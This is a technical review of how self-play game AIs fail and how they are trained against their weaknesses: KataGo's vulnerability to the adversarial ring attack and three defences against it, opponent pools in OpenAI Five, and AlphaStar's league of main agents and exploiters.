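In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it (the group's liberties). The adversary first places a small, seemingly dead group in one part of the board. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. Over about the next hundred moves, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside and then captures it, which decides the game. KataGo could save the ring with simple moves that someone with a few months' experience might find. Yet it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

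Researchers call this the cyclic attack because the stones form a closed loop. The name does not refer to strategy cycles, so "ring attack" is less confusing.

According to Wu, the network adds up a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information returns to where it started, and the network counts the same liberties again. The group then looks very safe, however few liberties it has.

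More search helps KataGo but does not remove the weakness. Wang and colleagues took ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 simulations per move, each the last position where it could still have won. With 500,000 simulations, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of them. Those games were against an earlier version of the adversary, which made its decisive move an average of six moves before the capture. After training against deeper search, the adversary made that move about eight moves before the capture, so KataGo had to look further ahead to see the danger. In five positions from games lost at 1 million simulations, KataGo still chose a losing move with 1 billion.

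The same adversary won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs trained by self-play, without further training. These rates are low, but the adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, and top human players almost never beat these programs.

People can learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs.

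The weakness extends to AlphaZero's method. Wang and colleagues cite a parallel experiment by Timbers and colleagues, who trained an attacker that won 65% of games against a replica of AlphaZero when the replica used 800 simulations per move. The replica was probably weaker than the KataGo networks here and may not have been superhuman.

### A cycle of adversary, KataGo and amateur

The adversary is bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it as both Black and White. In a month on a public server, it played more than 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level. KataGo plays like a professional even without search. The results form a strategy cycle that includes a superhuman player: the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary.

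Wang and colleagues present KataGo's weakness as evidence against the spinning-top hypothesis, which holds that cycles become rare as skill rises. How much it counts against the hypothesis depends on how one measures skill.

Suppose the payoff table contains only these three players. The adversary beats KataGo in 97% of games and, for simplicity, KataGo always beats the amateur and the amateur always beats the adversary. The Nash equilibrium then assigns probabilities of about 34% each to the adversary and KataGo, and 32% to the amateur. Czarnecki and colleagues' clustering method puts all three in the top cluster. Adding a human professional who beats both the amateur and the adversary moves the amateur down a cluster, but the professional takes the amateur's place in the cycle.

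A defender of the hypothesis could reply that KataGo is still far from perfect play and that cycles may fade at higher levels of skill. That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis very hard to test in full-sized Go. A defender could also reply that the adversary loses to nearly everyone except KataGo, so its average results place it near the bottom of the spinning top. The spinning-top shape could then still hold, with few cycles among strong all-round players, but KataGo's losses would undermine the practical conclusion that a learner past the middle is safe from strategies lower down. The theorem about pool size would apply here only if a novice-level program, an amateur and a superhuman program were all in the same layer.

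### Forgetting or a blind spot?

The way self-play generates games makes it more likely that KataGo never learned to handle rings than that it learned and then forgot.

Large rings are rare in normal play. To exploit KataGo's misjudgement of one, an opponent has to follow a plan for a hundred moves that gives up most of the board. In self-play, the opponent is a copy with the same misjudgement. Its search gives little weight to attacking a ring it rates as safe, so the defending side rarely learns that the ring was in danger. The weakness can therefore persist through millions of games in which neither side loses because of it.

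People have also beaten ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt with the ring attack, which again suggests a blind spot rather than forgetting. Forgetting would require each program to have learned to defend against the attack and then lost that skill, whereas a blind spot requires only that none of them saw enough of these positions in training.

KataGo lost a protection against the adversary during training, but probably not the ability to judge the danger. Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary against a very early version of KataGo, without search, and found that an attack which worked on the newest network did much worse against the early one. This would normally be a sign of forgetting or cycling. But in the games that the team's Go expert examined, from a stage when the adversary was just moving towards the ring attack, the early network didn't seem to recognise the trap. It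 made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save the group. Better players drop this habit because it wastes moves.

That interpretation rests on one expert's view of a small sample of games. A direct test would be to run KataGo's saved networks on a fixed set of ring positions and check whether any network saved before Wu added such positions to the training evaluated the rings correctly.

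If the weakness is a blind spot, training against a pool of KataGo's past versions would have helped little, because none of them is known to play the attack.

Forgetting is clearer in the adversaries. The passing adversary began by training against a mid-training version of KataGo and at one point beat it in over 90% of games. After more training against the newest network, its win rate against that older version fell to about 22%. After the researchers retrained the ring adversary against later networks, its win rate against the 2022 network, at 4,096 simulations, dropped from 97% to 56%.

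### Three defences

Wu began to repair the weakness in December 2022. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), by a team that includes several of the same researchers, examined this repair and two defences of the team's own. The team tested each defence by training new attackers against the defended network, because success against an old attack only shows that the network has learned to counter that attack.

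To defend against the ring attack, Wu starts a small share of self-play games from positions where the attack is already under way. He wrote the first set of positions by hand and used it to start about 0.08% of games, a share that later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The network plays these positions out against itself and learns how they end.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then froze the defender and trained the attacker against it.

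The third defence is a different type of network. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs use, or probably use, convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might therefore fail to recognise a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, in which every part of the board can directly influence every other part. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the program is just short of superhuman at 32,768 simulations per move.

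New attackers beat all three:

| Defence | Network attacked | New attack | KataGo-style simulations per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, relative to the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded positions | May 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Seeded positions | December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Seeded positions | December 2023 | ring | 4,096 / 65,536 | 65% / 27% | 13% |
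| Seeded positions | May 2024 | ring | 4,096 / 65,536 | 75% / 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | January 2024 | ring, final-round attacker | 4,096 / 65,536 | 59% / 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | January 2024 | ring, separately trained attacker | 512 / 4,096 | 81% / 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | January 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

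Wu's defence worked well against the attacks it covered. The original adversary won none of its 400 games against the May 2023 network with search. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the newer ring attack and the gift attack. By May, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 simulations had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker won none of 200 games. The researchers then spent 293 GPU-days training another ring attacker, starting from an existing one. It beat the May 2024 network in most games. The new rings differed from the old ones mainly in their size and in the shape of the stones inside, which makes little difference to a human defender.

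The vision transformer result needs more caution because the transformer had little training. The attacker's total compute was more than four times the defender's, although most of it went into training the original adversary that the attacker started from. The stronger evidence is that this original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 simulations without any adjustment. Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since an opponent with the same strength and the same way of judging positions gives little reason to explore. But the transformer also learned by self-play, so the experiment can't separate that cause from a more general limit of neural networks.

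### Did earlier attacks stay beaten?

In the nine-round experiment, each defender usually beat the attacker it had just trained against and all the earlier ones when it used at least 16 simulations per move. The final defender lost only a few percent of games to old attacks. With almost no search, the defenders remained vulnerable.

This retention was partly accidental. The defender trained on a window of recent data, as AlphaGo Zero did, but the window was large enough to hold every game from the previous rounds. The defender therefore kept learning from games against old attackers after it stopped playing them. Tseng and colleagues think this probably helped, but they didn't repeat the experiment with a shorter window, so nobody knows how much the defender would otherwise have forgotten.

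The attackers had no such memory, because each round's data dropped out of the window during the next round. They still tended to beat the older defenders, and the final attacker beat all of them, even with deep search. So the attackers could learn to beat new defenders without losing the ability to beat old ones.

The payoff table from this experiment looks like steady progress, since new defenders beat old attackers and new attackers beat old defenders, with no strategy cycle across rounds. But the last defender still lost 42% of games to the last attacker at 65,536 simulations. Training had removed successive versions of the ring attack without teaching the network a rule that covered them all.

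The defence made some attacks harder. The separately trained attacker made little progress against the final defender at 4,096 simulations, although at 256 it learned to win sooner than the original adversary had against the undefended network. The final defender was also weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of games to the 2022 KataGo network with equal search. The extra games against attackers may not be the only reason, because the researchers had also switched off several of KataGo's usual training features.

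Finding new attacks was the bottleneck, taking 18 times as much computing power as training the defender against them. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a fully robust program, but this would require a way to find attacks with much less computing power.

The newest network they attacked dates from May 2024, when KataGo was also starting to release stronger networks of a larger design. Their attack software couldn't run those without further work, so they didn't test them. Their win rates therefore don't show how KataGo's networks of 2025 and 2026 would fare against the known attacks or an attacker trained specifically to beat them.

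## OpenAI Five: a fifth of the games against past versions

OpenAI Five, the program that beat the Dota 2 world champions in 2019, played one in five of its training games against a pool of its past versions. The idea was more than twenty years old by then, and DeepMind had used it in the original AlphaGo before dropping it in AlphaGo Zero. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes how AlphaGo first learned from human games and then improved its policy network by playing the current version against earlier ones.

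### The hall of fame

Rosin and Belew introduced the "hall of fame" in *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution* (1997). Researchers in their field, evolutionary computing, improve a population of candidate programs by keeping the best and varying them. In competitive coevolution, two populations evolve against each other, so a program's score depends on which opponents it meets. Casas (2015) explains in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* that a population has limited room, and a strong opponent can drop out of it. Later programs then no longer have to beat that opponent. Rosin and Belew saved the best opponent of every generation and tested new programs against both saved and current opponents.

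One of Rosin and Belew's test games was Nim, in which players take turns removing objects from piles. Although Nim has perfect information and a short rule for perfect play, they found it hard for coevolution, and *A General Upper Bound for the Runtime of a Coevolutionary Algorithm* lists it among the intransitive games.

Nolfi and Floreano, who evolved robots to chase and escape each other, objected in 1998 that current opponents count for less as the hall of fame grows. If training draws opponents uniformly from all generations, the ten most recent make up 10% of the draws after 100 generations but 1% after 1,000. Programs may therefore end up specialising in beating past opponents.

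Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025) distinguish three kinds of progress in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*. Local progress is improvement against current opponents, historical progress is improvement against opponents from earlier generations, and global progress is improvement against all possible opponents. A hall of fame directly rewards historical progress, which leads to global progress only if strategies that beat many old opponents also work against unfamiliar ones. One way to estimate global progress is to play against opponents from a separate training run.

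Nolfi and Pagliuca compared four methods, including a hall of fame with uniform sampling, on simulated predator and prey robots. All four made global progress in the long run. The best method kept no archive and trained each candidate against some of the current opponents. It accepted the result only if the candidate also did well against the full set, including opponents it had not trained on.

### Sumo wrestlers and their past selves

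*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) directly tested opponent sampling with neural networks. Three of its five authors, Jakub Pachocki, Szymon Sidor and Ilya Sutskever, later worked on OpenAI Five.

Simulated bodies, a humanoid and a four-legged "ant", learned to wrestle in a ring, where a wrestler won by knocking the other over or pushing it out. At training step v, the opponent was a past version drawn uniformly from the steps between δv and v. The learner always met the latest version when δ = 1, as in plain self-play, and met versions from the whole of training when δ = 0, as in fictitious self-play.

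Bansal and colleagues trained one agent with each of four settings and had the four play one another. They compared the agents at 30 points in training, with 800 games for each comparison. Draws account for the rest of each pair of figures:

| Opponents drawn from | Humanoid, won / lost | Ant, won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| latest version only (δ = 1) | 25% / 53% | 34% / 41% |
| latest 20% of training (δ = 0.8) | 40% / 40% | 36% / 42% |
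| latest 50% of training (δ = 0.5) | 63% / 17% | 36% / 41% |
| all of training (δ = 0) | 35% / 54% | 50% / 32% |

Training against only the latest version gave the lowest win rate for both bodies, but the best alternative differed between them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps and is useless as an opponent, whereas an untrained ant can still compete in a small ring. For the ant, the first three settings gave almost equal win rates, so only training against the full history made a visible difference.

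The experiment trained one agent per setting, so some of these differences may be luck. It measured each agent's strength against other agents but did not test whether the agent could still beat its own past versions. Playing old opponents may have helped by preventing forgetting or by providing more varied practice.

Bansal and colleagues also trained two separate networks against each other's latest versions in a race to opposite goals. One got ahead early and the other never recovered, which is a different failure from cycling. Training against random old versions of the opponent was more stable, presumably because the weaker side could again win some games.

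Long training also made policies specialise against their opponent, and win rates oscillated as each side adapted to the other. The remedy was to train three policies together, each facing current and past versions of all three. The best humanoid from such a group did much better than the best of three trained separately, but for the ant there was little difference. A learner's past versions may therefore be too narrow a set of opponents, as KataGo's ring weakness also illustrates.

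### Training for Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five players compete on a map, each player controlling one hero. Heroes collect gold, buy items and grow stronger, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. A game lasts about 45 minutes. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes a network of about 159 million parameters that chooses an action 7.5 times per second, or roughly 20,000 times per game. A separate copy controls each of the five heroes. The network has a memory for what it has seen but doesn't search ahead, and it trains by the basic self-play loop. OpenAI Five lacked search and perfect information, two of the things that may have kept AlphaZero's training steady.

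The latest version of OpenAI Five played against itself in 80% of training games and against a past version in the other 20%. Berner and colleagues included past versions to avoid "strategy collapse", in which the agent can lose the ability to deal with many kinds of opponent because a few strategies are enough to beat its latest predecessor. They cite Balduzzi and colleagues' work on cyclic games, so the term covers both forgetting and cycling.

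The fixed split answers Nolfi and Floreano's objection, since past versions never take up more than a fifth of the games, however many versions accumulate. It also makes the scheme very different from fictitious play, which gives the latest opponent no special weight. Berner and colleagues call their method similar in spirit to fictitious play but note that they use the latest policy rather than an average one.

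### How the sampler chooses a past version

Every ten iterations, training adds a frozen copy of the current policy to the pool. (An iteration is 32 updates of the network's weights.) Each past version i has a score qᵢ, and the sampler draws it with probability

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ) / (e^(q₁) + … + e^(q_N)),

where N is the number of versions in the pool. A new entry starts with the highest score then in the pool, so it's as likely to be drawn as any other version. If the learner beats version i, its score changes to

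qᵢ − 0.01 / (N pᵢ).

If the learner loses, the score stays the same.

The division by pᵢ compensates for how rarely the sampler draws a version. Let wᵢ be the learner's win rate against version i. In any one pool game, the chance of drawing version i and beating it is pᵢwᵢ, so the expected fall in its score is

pᵢ · wᵢ · 0.01 / (N pᵢ) = 0.01 wᵢ / N.

The probability pᵢ cancels out. On average, each score falls at a rate that depends only on how often the learner beats that version.

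For example, suppose the pool has 100 versions and the learner beats version A in 90% of games and version B in 50%. If both start with the same score, then after 100,000 pool games A's has fallen by 9 on average and B's by 5. The difference of 4 makes the sampler e⁴, or about 55, times as likely to draw B, so the learner plays its pool games mostly against opponents it still often fails to beat.

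The rule responds much more slowly to forgetting. Suppose the learner now starts losing every game against A while still winning half its games against B. A's score doesn't rise, because the rule never raises scores. A becomes as likely an opponent as B only when B's score has fallen to the same level. B's score falls by 0.00005 per pool game on average, so this takes another 80,000 pool games.

A single lucky win by the learner can also remove a rarely sampled version from training for a long time. If A's probability has dropped to 1 in 100,000, one win against it lowers its score by 10 and makes it about 22,000 times less likely to be drawn relative to the others. This can happen even if the learner is by then losing four games in five to A. The published rule doesn't guarantee any past version a share of games, whereas AlphaStar reserves some for opponents that its main agent has started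 losing to again.

The sampler also adapts more slowly as the pool grows, because the expected fall is divided by N, the pool size. OpenAI Five had gone through about 220,000 iterations by early April 2019, so the pool held about 22,000 versions if every tenth iteration added one and none were removed. At that size, separating A from B by a factor of 55 would take 22 million pool games instead of 100,000.

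### What OpenAI could see during training

Berner and colleagues plotted the sampler's probability of choosing each past version at several points early in training. When the learner was improving quickly, the probability dropped steeply with a version's age, so the learner rarely played old versions. Later, the probability was spread over many more versions. The researchers conclude that progress slowed after a warm-up period and that much older versions were still challenging opponents.

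That reading is plausible, but the rule would produce some of the spread anyway. In a larger pool, each version keeps its probability for longer, even if the learner beats it just as often. Old versions could also remain frequent opponents because the learner returned to old weaknesses. Win rates against individual past versions would help separate these explanations, but Berner and colleagues don't report them.

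OpenAI measured progress mainly with TrueSkill, a rating system that, like Elo, gives each player a single number. A difference of about 8.3 points corresponds to an 80% win rate. To rate each new version, OpenAI played it against 83 reference agents, most of them saved earlier in the same training run, until it had 750 results.

The choice of opponents made this a poor test for forgetting. To get the most information from each game, the system avoided reference agents rated more than 10 points above or below the version under test, since one side would win more than 85% of those games. Once the learner was well ahead of an old version, the two rarely met again in the rating games. If a version from March had forgotten how to handle a strategy used by a version from the previous September, and the September version was rated 30 points lower, the system would normally not schedule the game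 that could reveal the problem.

### World champions and the public

Games against humans test OpenAI Five outside self-play. It lost both of its games at The International, the main Dota 2 tournament, in August 2018. From October, it won all 12 games against professional teams that Berner and colleagues list, including both games of its best-of-three match against the world champions, OG, on 13 April 2019. The match is strong evidence of skill, but OG had only two games to find a weakness, so it is weak evidence about how exploitable OpenAI Five was.

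OpenAI then opened the program to the public for four days in an event called OpenAI Five Arena. It wanted to find out whether people could consistently exploit the program with creative or unusual play. In total, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games, and OpenAI Five won 99.4% of them. It lost 42 games to 29 teams.

The win rate includes 3,140 games that OpenAI counted as wins because the humans abandoned them, some right after the teams had chosen their heroes. The program won 99.0% of the 4,117 games played to the end, so the abandoned games make little difference to the win rate.

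The repeated losses to the same teams are more relevant. Twenty-nine teams won 42 games, so 13 of the wins went to teams that had already won. If a team won repeatedly with the same plan, this would suggest a blind spot that people could find and exploit, though a very strong team could also win more than once without exploiting one. Berner and colleagues don't say how the 42 games were won or whether any team repeated a plan.

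The Arena would have exposed a weakness that people could stumble on quickly, but the average team played only 2.3 games. The adversary that beat KataGo needed about a million training games to learn its attack, which a human could then copy. Berner and colleagues report no agent trained solely to beat a frozen version of OpenAI Five.

OpenAI trained a second program, called Rerun, from scratch over two months in 2019, using the final versions of the game and the network design. Rerun learned by the same kind of self-play and did not train against OpenAI Five. It used about a fifth of OpenAI Five's computing power and won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five's final version. If the Elo formula held, that would be a rating gap of more than 670 points.

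Rerun was trained in a separate run, so the match tests global progress in Nolfi and Pagliuca's sense. It shows that the program that beat the world champions was still highly exploitable, but it doesn't show why. OpenAI Five had spent ten months adapting to changes in the game and in its own network, while Rerun had trained under the final conditions throughout. Rerun's advantage could come from stronger play in general, from strategies that happen to work well against OpenAI Five, or from both.

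### The untested 20%

Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five, Rerun and the baseline for their smaller experiments all played 20% of their games against past versions. They varied many other settings, including the amount of data per update, the age of that data, the number of heroes and the amount of randomness in the agent's choices. They report no run that used a different share or left out past versions.

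No published result shows how much the pool of past versions helped OpenAI Five or whether it was necessary, partly because training was expensive. Berner and colleagues say they set many details, even some large ones, for historical reasons or after preliminary tests. The wrestling experiment supports using some past versions, but it can't justify the 20% share. It didn't test a fixed mix of past versions and the latest one, and the best range of past versions differed between its two bodies.

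A short comparison might not have settled the matter anyway, because forgetting may only matter after months of training, when the learner has had time to discover a strategy, abandon it and forget how to beat it. Most of OpenAI's smaller experiments covered about the first week of training at an eighth of Rerun's scale.

### A reward and a game that kept changing

OpenAI Five was also rewarded for more than winning. Each hero earned 5 points for a win, gained points for gold, experience, health and damage to enemy buildings, and lost points for dying. Destroying a barracks, one of the buildings in the enemy base, was worth 6 points. All rewards except the one for winning shrank by 40% every ten minutes, so a barracks destroyed after 30 minutes earned about 1.3. OpenAI subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's, which kept the total across both teams at zero.

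These extra rewards sped up learning. In a small test without them, the agent still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, but needed far more games. The extra rewards can also steer training away from winning. While debugging, a member of the team found that setting 128 leftover parameters to zero gave a version that won about 55% of its games against the unmodified one. Berner and colleagues think training had not found this improvement because it hardly changed the shaped reward.

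A further setting, called team spirit and written τ, controlled how far heroes shared rewards. If hero i earned ρᵢ and the team's average was ρ̄, the hero received

rᵢ = (1 − τ) ρᵢ + τ ρ̄.

If one hero earned 1 point and its four teammates earned none, that hero received 0.76 and each teammate 0.06 at τ = 0.3. At τ = 1, all five received 0.2. Lower values helped early in training, when heroes were learning individual skills. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during the run, so the older versions in the pool had trained on rewards that depended more on each hero's own points.

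Valve, the game's publisher, also released three major updates during the run, and OpenAI switched to the final version only eight days before the OG match. Meanwhile, OpenAI kept adding items, actions and information that the network could use. Training from scratch after each change would have cost too much, so the team modified the existing network instead, a procedure it called surgery and performed more than twenty times in ten months.

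The simplest change adds inputs. If a layer multiplies its inputs x by a matrix of weights W, the new matrix is [W 0], with zeros in the columns for the new inputs. The network at first behaves exactly as before, and training can then move the new weights away from zero. Other changes preserve the network's behaviour only approximately.

The frozen versions in the opponent pool also needed surgery, because they had to run on the new code. Berner and colleagues warn that if surgery changed how the network behaved, these old versions would play worse for the rest of training, since they could not recover by learning as the current version could.

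Even perfect surgery left the old versions at a disadvantage, because only the learner had trained with the new rules and items. The learner might therefore beat an old version more often after an update without having found a better way to counter its strategy. Those wins would still make the sampler draw the old version less often. TrueSkill ratings had the same bias, since OpenAI rated the versions on the final form of the game.

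Sudden changes could also spoil the training games. In Dota 2, buyback lets players pay gold to revive a dead hero immediately. Fixed rules controlled buyback at first. When OpenAI switched control to the network all at once, it used buyback badly on both sides. Training then adapted the rest of its strategy to games full of these mistakes, and its overall skill fell. OpenAI solved this by introducing new actions in a small share of games and gradually increasing that share.

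Varied starting conditions may have partly served the same purpose as the opponent pool. For each training game, OpenAI drew two random teams from 17 heroes and varied the heroes' starting strength, the items they bought and the health of a powerful neutral monster. With this variation, the training games include many different situations even if all the opponents are recent.

OpenAI introduced one of these measures to counter a narrow strategy. Its heroes tended to stay together on one of the map's three main paths and fight whatever came, which gave up resources elsewhere. OpenAI assigned heroes to random paths and penalised them for leaving. A later test found little benefit from this, so even a reasonable explanation for why varied training helps may be wrong.

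### Divine Rapier

Rerun had one setback that looks like cycling. Its agents had access from the start to all the items that OpenAI had introduced gradually in the first run, including a powerful weapon called Divine Rapier. As the agents began to use it, their reward and TrueSkill rating fell. When OpenAI repeated the run with the weapon banned, the rating continued to rise.

Berner and colleagues describe a negative feedback loop and explain it by highly variable rewards, not by strategies beating one another in a circle. A hero who dies drops the Rapier, and either team can pick it up, so a single death can move a very valuable item from one side to the other. This may make rewards much more variable. Training uses a value function, the network's estimate of the reward still to come, to judge whether a choice turned out better or worse than expected. With highly variable rewards, the agent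 may fail to learn a reliable estimate, and its updates get worse.

This could also explain why the first run had no such trouble. OpenAI added the Rapier to that run only after raising team spirit to 1. At that setting, teammates shared rewards equally, so it mattered less which hero earned them. Berner and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and report no experiment that varied team spirit with the Rapier available.

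The falling rating is consistent with both this explanation and cycling, because either could make the agent worse against fixed opponents. Games between successive versions would be more informative. If the agent were cycling through strategies, each new version should still beat the one just before it, even while its rating falls. If unreliable value estimates were the cause, newer versions would have no such advantage and might also lose to their predecessors.

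## AlphaStar: how the league was built

DeepMind's AlphaStar learned StarCraft II in a league of learning agents and frozen players, where each kind of agent had its own rule for choosing opponents. DeepMind intended three of the twelve learning agents for use after training and used the other nine to produce opponents for them. OpenAI Five drew its opponents from its own history, so it faced only strategies that had arisen in its own training. AlphaStar's league also included agents that looked for weaknesses, much as the adversary did with a frozen KataGo network, but they did so while training was still going on.

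### Why StarCraft II invites cycles

Each player in StarCraft II starts with a base and a dozen workers. The workers gather resources, which the player uses for buildings, research and an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. Players choose one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings.

StarCraft II players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. To learn what the opponent is building, a player must scout, which means sending a unit to look. By the time the scout arrives, both sides have spent resources on a plan. In Go, one can in principle find the best move by working backwards from the final positions. That doesn't work in StarCraft II, because a player often can't tell which of many possible positions the game is in. If a player always opens the same way, an opponent who expects it can prepare the counter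 without scouting. Good play may therefore require some randomness, as in rock-paper-scissors.

DeepMind's October 2019 post *AlphaStar*, about the published version, illustrates such a cycle with three Protoss units. Immortals beat Stalkers but can't shoot at aircraft, so they lose to Void Rays, which fly. Stalkers can shoot down Void Rays. The cycle is looser in real games, because armies mix units and players can switch plans partway through.

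Choosing a strategy can also be studied as a game in itself. Tavares, Azpúrua and colleagues (2021) did this in *Rock, Paper, StarCraft*, treating programs from a 2015 StarCraft tournament as the available strategies. They compared several ways of choosing among the programs, including a Nash equilibrium, and found it useful to depart from the equilibrium when the opponent chose badly. So the policy that is hardest to exploit may not win most often against a given set of opponents.

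Many StarCraft strategies are also useless until a player can carry out every part of them. *AlphaStar* (Choi, 2020), a master's thesis by one of the system's developers, gives the example of the Banshee, a Terran aircraft that can turn invisible. To use it well, a player has to scout the opponent's defences, put up the right series of buildings, produce the Banshee, research its cloak, and then attack, hide and retreat at the right moments. If any step is missing, the player would do better to avoid the plan. A learner that explores by small random changes will almost never find the whole sequence.

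Cycling and blind spots are harder to avoid when a new strategy takes practice before it wins. Suppose a learner is good with ground units. Its first clumsy attempts with aircraft lose games, so training makes them rarer, and it never practises enough to find out what aircraft can do. Its opponent is a copy that has also stopped using aircraft, so neither side learns to defend against them. A strategy that has a good counter can then look unbeatable because no agent in training can play the counter well.

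In its October post, DeepMind used "forgetting" to mean both losing an old skill and the rock-paper-scissors cycle that can result. Some parts of the league address one problem more than the other.

### The version of January 2019

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an earlier post with the same main title, presented a first version in January of that year. That version played only Protoss against Protoss, on a single map. After learning from human games, it trained for 14 days in a league that grew as new agents branched off from existing ones. The originals stayed in the league as frozen opponents.

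Each agent in this league had its own aim, which changed during training. One agent might have to beat a single competitor, while another might have to beat a range of competitors and also build more of a particular unit. The published league has a much simpler scheme with three fixed roles.

Early in training, the agents favoured quick, risky attacks, such as rushes with Photon Cannons (defensive towers) or Dark Templars (invisible fighters). Later agents replaced these with other strategies, such as building extra workers for a stronger economy. Frozen copies of earlier agents still rush in training games after the current agents have stopped, so a learner still has to know how to stop a rush.

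The final product was a set of networks. DeepMind computed a Nash equilibrium over the players in the league and drew agents from it at random, without replacement, so a professional playing a five-game match would meet a new agent in each game and could not exploit the same network in two games.

In December 2018, this version beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional who normally plays Zerg but had to play Protoss, 5–0. It also beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the strongest Protoss players, 5–0. In those games, AlphaStar received the details of every visible unit on the map at once, whereas a human has to move a camera to see them. DeepMind then trained a version that had to use a camera, and MaNa beat a prototype of it in an exhibition game.

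The prototype had trained for only seven days and had to manage the camera, and MaNa had already played five games against AlphaStar. He may also have found a blind spot in the prototype. A single game can't show which of these explains its loss. But DeepMind's internal ratings had put the camera version above 7,000, almost level with the version without a camera and higher than DeepMind's estimates for both professionals. A rating based on games within the league doesn't show whether a human can find a weakness that the league's agents have missed.

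### Main agents and exploiters

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) describes DeepMind's final AlphaStar league. The league covers all three races and several maps, and its agents use a camera. It starts only from networks trained on human games, whereas the January league had built on agents from earlier experiments.

According to DeepMind, even fictitious self-play had not produced strong enough agents. The October post compares the alternative, the league, to friends who practise together. A sparring partner is useful if it keeps attacking one player's weak points until that player learns to cover them, even if it can't beat every possible opponent.

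The league therefore has main agents, which must beat everyone, and two kinds of exploiter. From time to time, training freezes a copy of each learning agent and adds it to the league as a new player. All learning agents start from networks trained on human games, and a reset returns an exploiter's weights to that starting point:

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
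| Number | 3, one per race | 3, one per race | 6, two per race |
| Opponents | 35% self-play, 50% PFSP over all frozen players, 15% PFSP over forgotten main players and past main exploiters | current main agents, or their past versions | PFSP over all frozen players |
| When training freezes a copy | every 2 billion steps | after beating all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | after beating every player in the league in more than 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
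| Reset after the copy | never | always | 25% of the time |

PFSP is prioritised fictitious self-play, the weighted version of fictitious self-play.

Main agents play 35% of their games in self-play, which keeps the fast learning that comes from an equally strong opponent. This is broader than playing against an exact copy, because the current main agents of all three races play one another. If a main agent has no forgotten opponents or strong past exploiters to face, the 15% of games reserved for them also goes to self-play, raising its share to half. OpenAI Five used self-play for 80% of its games.

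Main exploiters only have to beat the main agents, so they can use a risky plan that would lose to most other players. When a main exploiter reaches its threshold, a frozen copy of it joins the main agents' opponents. Suppose a main exploiter learns a rush that beats all three main agents in 80% of games. The main agents win only 20% of their games against the frozen copy, so they meet it often until they learn to stop the rush. Meanwhile, the exploiter has gone back to its starting point and is training to beat the improved main agents. If the main agents later lose the ability to stop the rush, the frozen copy starts winning again and they meet it more often.

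A freshly reset exploiter would lose nearly every game against a strong main agent and learn very little. Like the adversary trained against KataGo, a main exploiter therefore starts on weaker opponents, playing past versions of the main agents when it wins fewer than 20% of its games against the current ones. (The journal article's wording, "half of the time, and if" the chance of winning is below 20%, leaves it unclear whether a main exploiter also plays past versions in half its games when it is doing better than that.)

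League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. They face all the frozen players, including past exploiters, so a trick that works only against the current main agents isn't enough. But no main exploiter trains against them, so a league exploiter can have serious weaknesses and still be a useful opponent.

Vinyals and colleagues say they reset the exploiters to promote diversity. An exploiter that kept its weights might keep producing variants of the same trick, as the attackers of the defended KataGo networks later did with their rings of stones. A main exploiter resets after every copy it adds to the league. A league exploiter resets after one copy in four on average, so it has longer to develop a strategy.

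### How often exploiters reached their thresholds

The 70% thresholds probably mattered less than the timeouts. Vinyals and colleagues mention that a main agent's player number 40 dates from day 20 of training, so 2 billion steps took about 12 hours. Their reported training speed of roughly 50,000 steps per second per agent gives 11 hours. At 12 hours per player, each main agent would add about 88 frozen players over 44 days.

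If the exploiters learned at the same speed and never reached their thresholds, the timeouts alone would add another 88 players for each league exploiter and 44 for each main exploiter. The total would be

3 × 88 + 6 × 88 + 3 × 44 = 924.

The reported total is almost 900 players. The figures are approximate, but the total would probably be higher if many exploiters had succeeded early, because each early success would have added players faster. Most exploiters therefore seem to have entered the league because their time ran out.

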